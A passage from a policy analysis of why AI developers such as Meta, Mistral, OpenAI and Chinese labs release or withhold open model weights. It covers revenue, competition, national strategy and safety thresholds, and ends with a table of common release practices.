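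| Revenue | Developers sell their strongest models and give away weaker ones, or charge large companies | Gemini and Gemma; GPT-5 and gpt-oss; Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open | DeepSeek-R1, the company's strongest model, under a licence that lets anyone resell it |
| National strategy | Developers publish when their government wants its country's models to spread, and hold back when it wants to protect a lead | gpt-oss; Mistral's models | Muse Spark, closed after Washington had begun encouraging open weights; Kimi K3.1 Pro, published after China proposed export controls |

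Safety and revenue are the hardest reasons to separate, because both can lead a company to keep its best model closed. Decisions that only one of them explains are more informative. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 while publishing a larger one. It wasn't selling access to either, so unfinished safety testing is the better explanation. Mistral's research-only licences of 2024 protected its income but did nothing for safety, because anyone, including attackers, could download the weights, and only businesses had to pay.

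Competition can make it profitable to give a model away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how a developer can turn an ability its rivals charge for into a cheap commodity, which draws other companies to its models and may raise demand for its other products. *Time* reported in 2024 that Meta's open releases had put its competitors under financial pressure. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that year that releasing Llama cost Meta less than it would cost a company whose business is selling access to models.

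OpenAI's return to open weights also fits this explanation. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He announced the planned open model two months later. OpenAI may have been considering one already, but R1 made not having one a greater disadvantage.

National strategy is a better explanation for what companies tell governments than for when they release models. When gpt-oss came out, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Zuckerberg has said something similar while asking the US government to loosen restrictions on training data. Both men also had commercial reasons to release their models, regardless of national strategy.

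### How Meta's explanation changed

Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, whose main arguments are collected in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source AI*. He wrote that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. He also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. In his view, testers should compare the help a model gives with what someone could quickly find through a search engine.

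Mark Zuckerberg left himself an exception to releasing models openly. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) reports that he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open. He came close to using that exception in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened.

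Test results for Meta's next model, Muse Spark, can't have prompted this warning. Meta spent nine months building the model (Quartz, 2026), so the work had barely begun in July 2025. But Meta's business plans were already changing. Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Meta was hiring a new research team. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that over the following year the company prioritized proprietary models it could charge for.

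The evidence on safety came later, in June 2026, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy didn’t work* reports that he said Meta kept the model closed because it couldn't safely contain these risks in an open release. In its April safety report, Meta had rated the model's chemical and biological risk as likely high before safeguards, which supports his account.

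Keeping the model closed also suited Meta commercially. *Life After Llama* points out that the private API positioned Meta to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg doesn't seem to have regarded the change as permanent. On launch day he promised that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports.

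He wrote about openness again on 10 August 2026 in another essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Its central argument is about the balance of power. It argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, cases would come out more fairly than they do now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair their systems.

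The comparison works fairly well for lawsuits, where both sides appear before the same judge. It works less well for hacking, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair them all. It is weakest for biology, where a patient can't use a model to become immune. Zuckerberg partly concedes this. He proposes that governments control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and that developers keep working to reduce the risk in their models. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases emerge. Changing strategy at that point would work for a hosted model but would come too late for weights already published.

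Wide distribution also doesn't require open weights, since Meta can give billions of people a free hosted service. In September Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train advanced models and not release them, but added that Meta doesn't open everything either, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Muse Wonder counts as released by that standard, although nobody can download it.

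The essay also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people do with their AI agents. Meta had counted long-term monitoring of users among the reasons its hosted models were safe enough. A private mode would therefore remove part of what makes a hosted model safer than a downloaded one, unless Meta finds another way to detect misuse.

Meta's evidence of danger grew stronger between April and August. If Meta had decided on test results alone, it should have kept version 1.2 closed for the reason Wang gave in June. The arrival of Kimi K3 and Meta's extra safety training favoured release, but the essay mentions neither.

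The market had changed more clearly. In April, Muse Spark was the only model of its generation that Meta could sell. By October, Meta had stronger ones, and most of the best open models were Chinese, which left room for an American alternative. Zuckerberg writes in the essay that even a two-month lead in AI is incredibly valuable. Meta kept version 1.2 as a hosted-only model for 71 days before publishing the weights. The similar length of time may be a coincidence, but a company that believes such a lead is valuable has good reason to sell a model while it is new and give it away later.

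Meta's treatment of distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also suggests commercial motives. The essay defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) contrasts this position with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. But according to Lambert, two months later Meta attached conditions to the outputs of Muse Spark Open and to models derived from it.

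Safety evidence is a credible reason for keeping the first Muse Spark closed, though probably not the only one. Market conditions more easily explain the decision to release its successor with open weights.

### Mistral's case for customer control

Mistral argues that open weights protect customers from a vendor's restrictions. A company that rents a model depends on the vendor's prices and rules about what the model may answer. A European company that rents from an American vendor also depends on American policy. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model if any of these change. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral's approach also serves France's aim of sovereignty in AI.

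Mistral hasn't always given customers this protection, since its research-only licences of 2024 left businesses dependent on its permission.

With Large 4, Mistral applied the argument to cyber defence. A closed model may refuse a security team's requests, as Hugging Face found during the July break-in, or its vendor may suspend the team's account.

Releasing a model openly to help defenders also gives attackers the same tool. The public version of Mistral's model refuses nearly all harmful cyber requests, by Mistral's count, so a defender whose legitimate request looks harmful may have to remove the refusals, and an attacker can remove them in the same way. To help defenders without helping attackers, Mistral gave a less moderated version only to selected partners and authorities, choosing its users as closed developers do.

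Mistral could reply that attackers already have GLM-5.3, while a hospital or a small ministry may never get into an American company's programme for trusted defenders. This is a good reply if Large 4 is no better at hacking than the open models attackers already have, and if the hospital has people who can run a model with a trillion weights or a supplier who will do it for them.

### What Chinese developers say

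Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the outlet 暗涌 in July 2024 that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology is changing fast. He described open source as more a matter of culture than of business, and said it earns respect and helps attract talented people.

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers, Justin Wong, wrote that a closed K2 would have received far less attention. Outsiders had also adapted the model to new hardware within a day, which his small team couldn't have done. He thought that publishing weights forces a developer to build a better model, because the developer can't use other software on its servers to hide the model's weaknesses.

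Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that open models would create more value and have more uses than closed ones, and that Alibaba wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from services around it, and Alibaba sells cloud computing to companies that run AI. Alibaba still kept its strongest model, Qwen3-Max, closed that September.

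These statements fit the competition explanation well. A lesser-known company gains users, staff and free engineering from an open release. Foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a server in China can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone resell R1, which makes sense if the company valued reputation above income from the model.

Z.ai has given the most attention to safety. In the framework Z.ai helped write, Tse and colleagues argue that openness lets people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect and reduces dependence on any single provider, but that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model. None of the other three statements gives a condition for withholding a model.

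The Chinese government's wishes are harder to infer from the releases. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, according to The Next Web. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October could work against open releases. Özcan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Beijing might one day restrict such releases to protect its strategic interests.

### Whether open models should stay behind the frontier

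By August 2025, both OpenAI and Meta seemed to accept that open models should trail the best closed ones. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes open image models, argues against this in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He concedes that open models are easier to misuse and that nobody can withdraw them, but he objects to developers and lawmakers treating uncertainty about a risk as a reason to restrict access.

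Brooks argues that an estimate of risk should include how confident people are in it, as well as how likely and severe the harm would be. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only with good evidence that its risk is unacceptable and that no cheaper measure would reduce it. Such measures need not involve the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, banks can block payments, and software makers can repair flaws.

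Brooks also thinks caution has a drawback that its supporters overlook. If the best models are always closed, every business and public agency must rent them from a few firms and cannot inspect or adapt them. He calls this digital feudalism. Licensing or liability rules can reinforce it, because a company can comply with them much more easily if it keeps control of its model than if it has given copies to everyone.

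Özcan and colleagues start from the opposite default, at least for the most capable models, which they want developers to release openly only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively. Most models would still qualify for full release. A model above a safety threshold but valuable to science would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would keep the model private, even if most of the world never got access to it.

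The three researchers want government AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds, so that one company can't publish what another considers too dangerous. They compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra protections because it might help with weapons, with the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks and which anyone could download. The example shows that companies were applying different rules, but a general benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with weapons, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

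If a model leaks from the verified-access tier, as Meta's first LLaMA did, it becomes an open-weight model. Sandboxes avoid this problem, although researchers can do less in them.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The best reply is that this would also keep useful cybersecurity abilities from defenders such as Hugging Face. Papadatos could answer that a developer can give trusted defenders a capable model without publishing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, a few firms would again decide whom to trust.

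Brooks disagrees with Özcan and colleagues mostly about who has to prove what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The release is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.1%. If the best tests can show only that the increase is between 0.01% and 1%, the evidence doesn't settle the question. Brooks's default would allow the release, and Özcan and colleagues' default would prevent it.

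Özcan and colleagues can reply to Brooks that release is irreversible, so a developer can correct the mistake of withholding a safe model but not that of releasing a dangerous one. They also warn that clear evidence of harm may arrive only after the damage. Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. A year later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so the evidence for dangerous hacking ability, at least, is now much stronger.

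Brooks's best reply is that nobody can show that a general-purpose tool is safe, so a strict version of the opposite rule would keep every highly capable model closed indefinitely. Each year of delay also leaves customers more dependent on a few suppliers, which may be hard to undo as well.

Brooks would accept a duty on developers to have outsiders evaluate a frontier model before release, to share the findings with government institutes and to document the reasons for the release decision. Özcan and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, want the same duty and a threshold that can stop the release.

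### Which practices are norms

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to open a model. Some individual practices have nonetheless become common. The table's counts cover the eight main developers compared here: Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Practice | Developers | How established |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results in numbers, for at least one open model | All eight | A norm, but some publish late or stopped |
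| A standard permissive licence, for at least one model | All except Moonshot, which modified one | A norm |
| A companion classifier | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral | Common |
| Hosted access before the weights of the same model | Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026 | Becoming common |
| Public risk thresholds | Meta, Google, OpenAI | Mostly American |
| Published tests of a version without refusals | OpenAI; Meta for a hosted model | Rare |
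| Published tests after training for harmful tasks | OpenAI | One developer |
| Board approval of release criteria | Meta, announced in August 2026 | One developer |

Surveys that include other companies show a similar pattern. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, data curation was the only safeguard that most developers mentioned, and none mentioned staged release. The hosted previews of 2026 are therefore a fairly recent change, although some developers may have staged earlier releases without saying so.

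*Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine providers, including several that mainly sell closed models. Seven published numerical safety results, and six compared results across successive versions. A hosted model can change without its users noticing, and none of the nine had a public way to prove that the model people were using was the one it had tested.

Developers of open-weight models could easily show which version of a model was tested. The files don't change after download, so a developer could publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights, alongside the test results. Anyone could recalculate it to confirm that the results apply to their copy. This would have been useful for Mistral Large 4, whose training continued after outsiders began testing it.

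The common release practices tend to be cheap or to help sell the model. A permissive licence attracts users, and a hosted preview brings in customers and feedback. Companies have less incentive to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, since the tests cost money and the results can delay a launch.

The developers of Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions, run such tests anyway. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they make a version of each release candidate with its refusals removed, test it themselves and give it to outside evaluators. They also test each candidate by hand, and a bad result can block the release. They have less revenue at stake than Meta or OpenAI, so they may find it easier to accept a delay.
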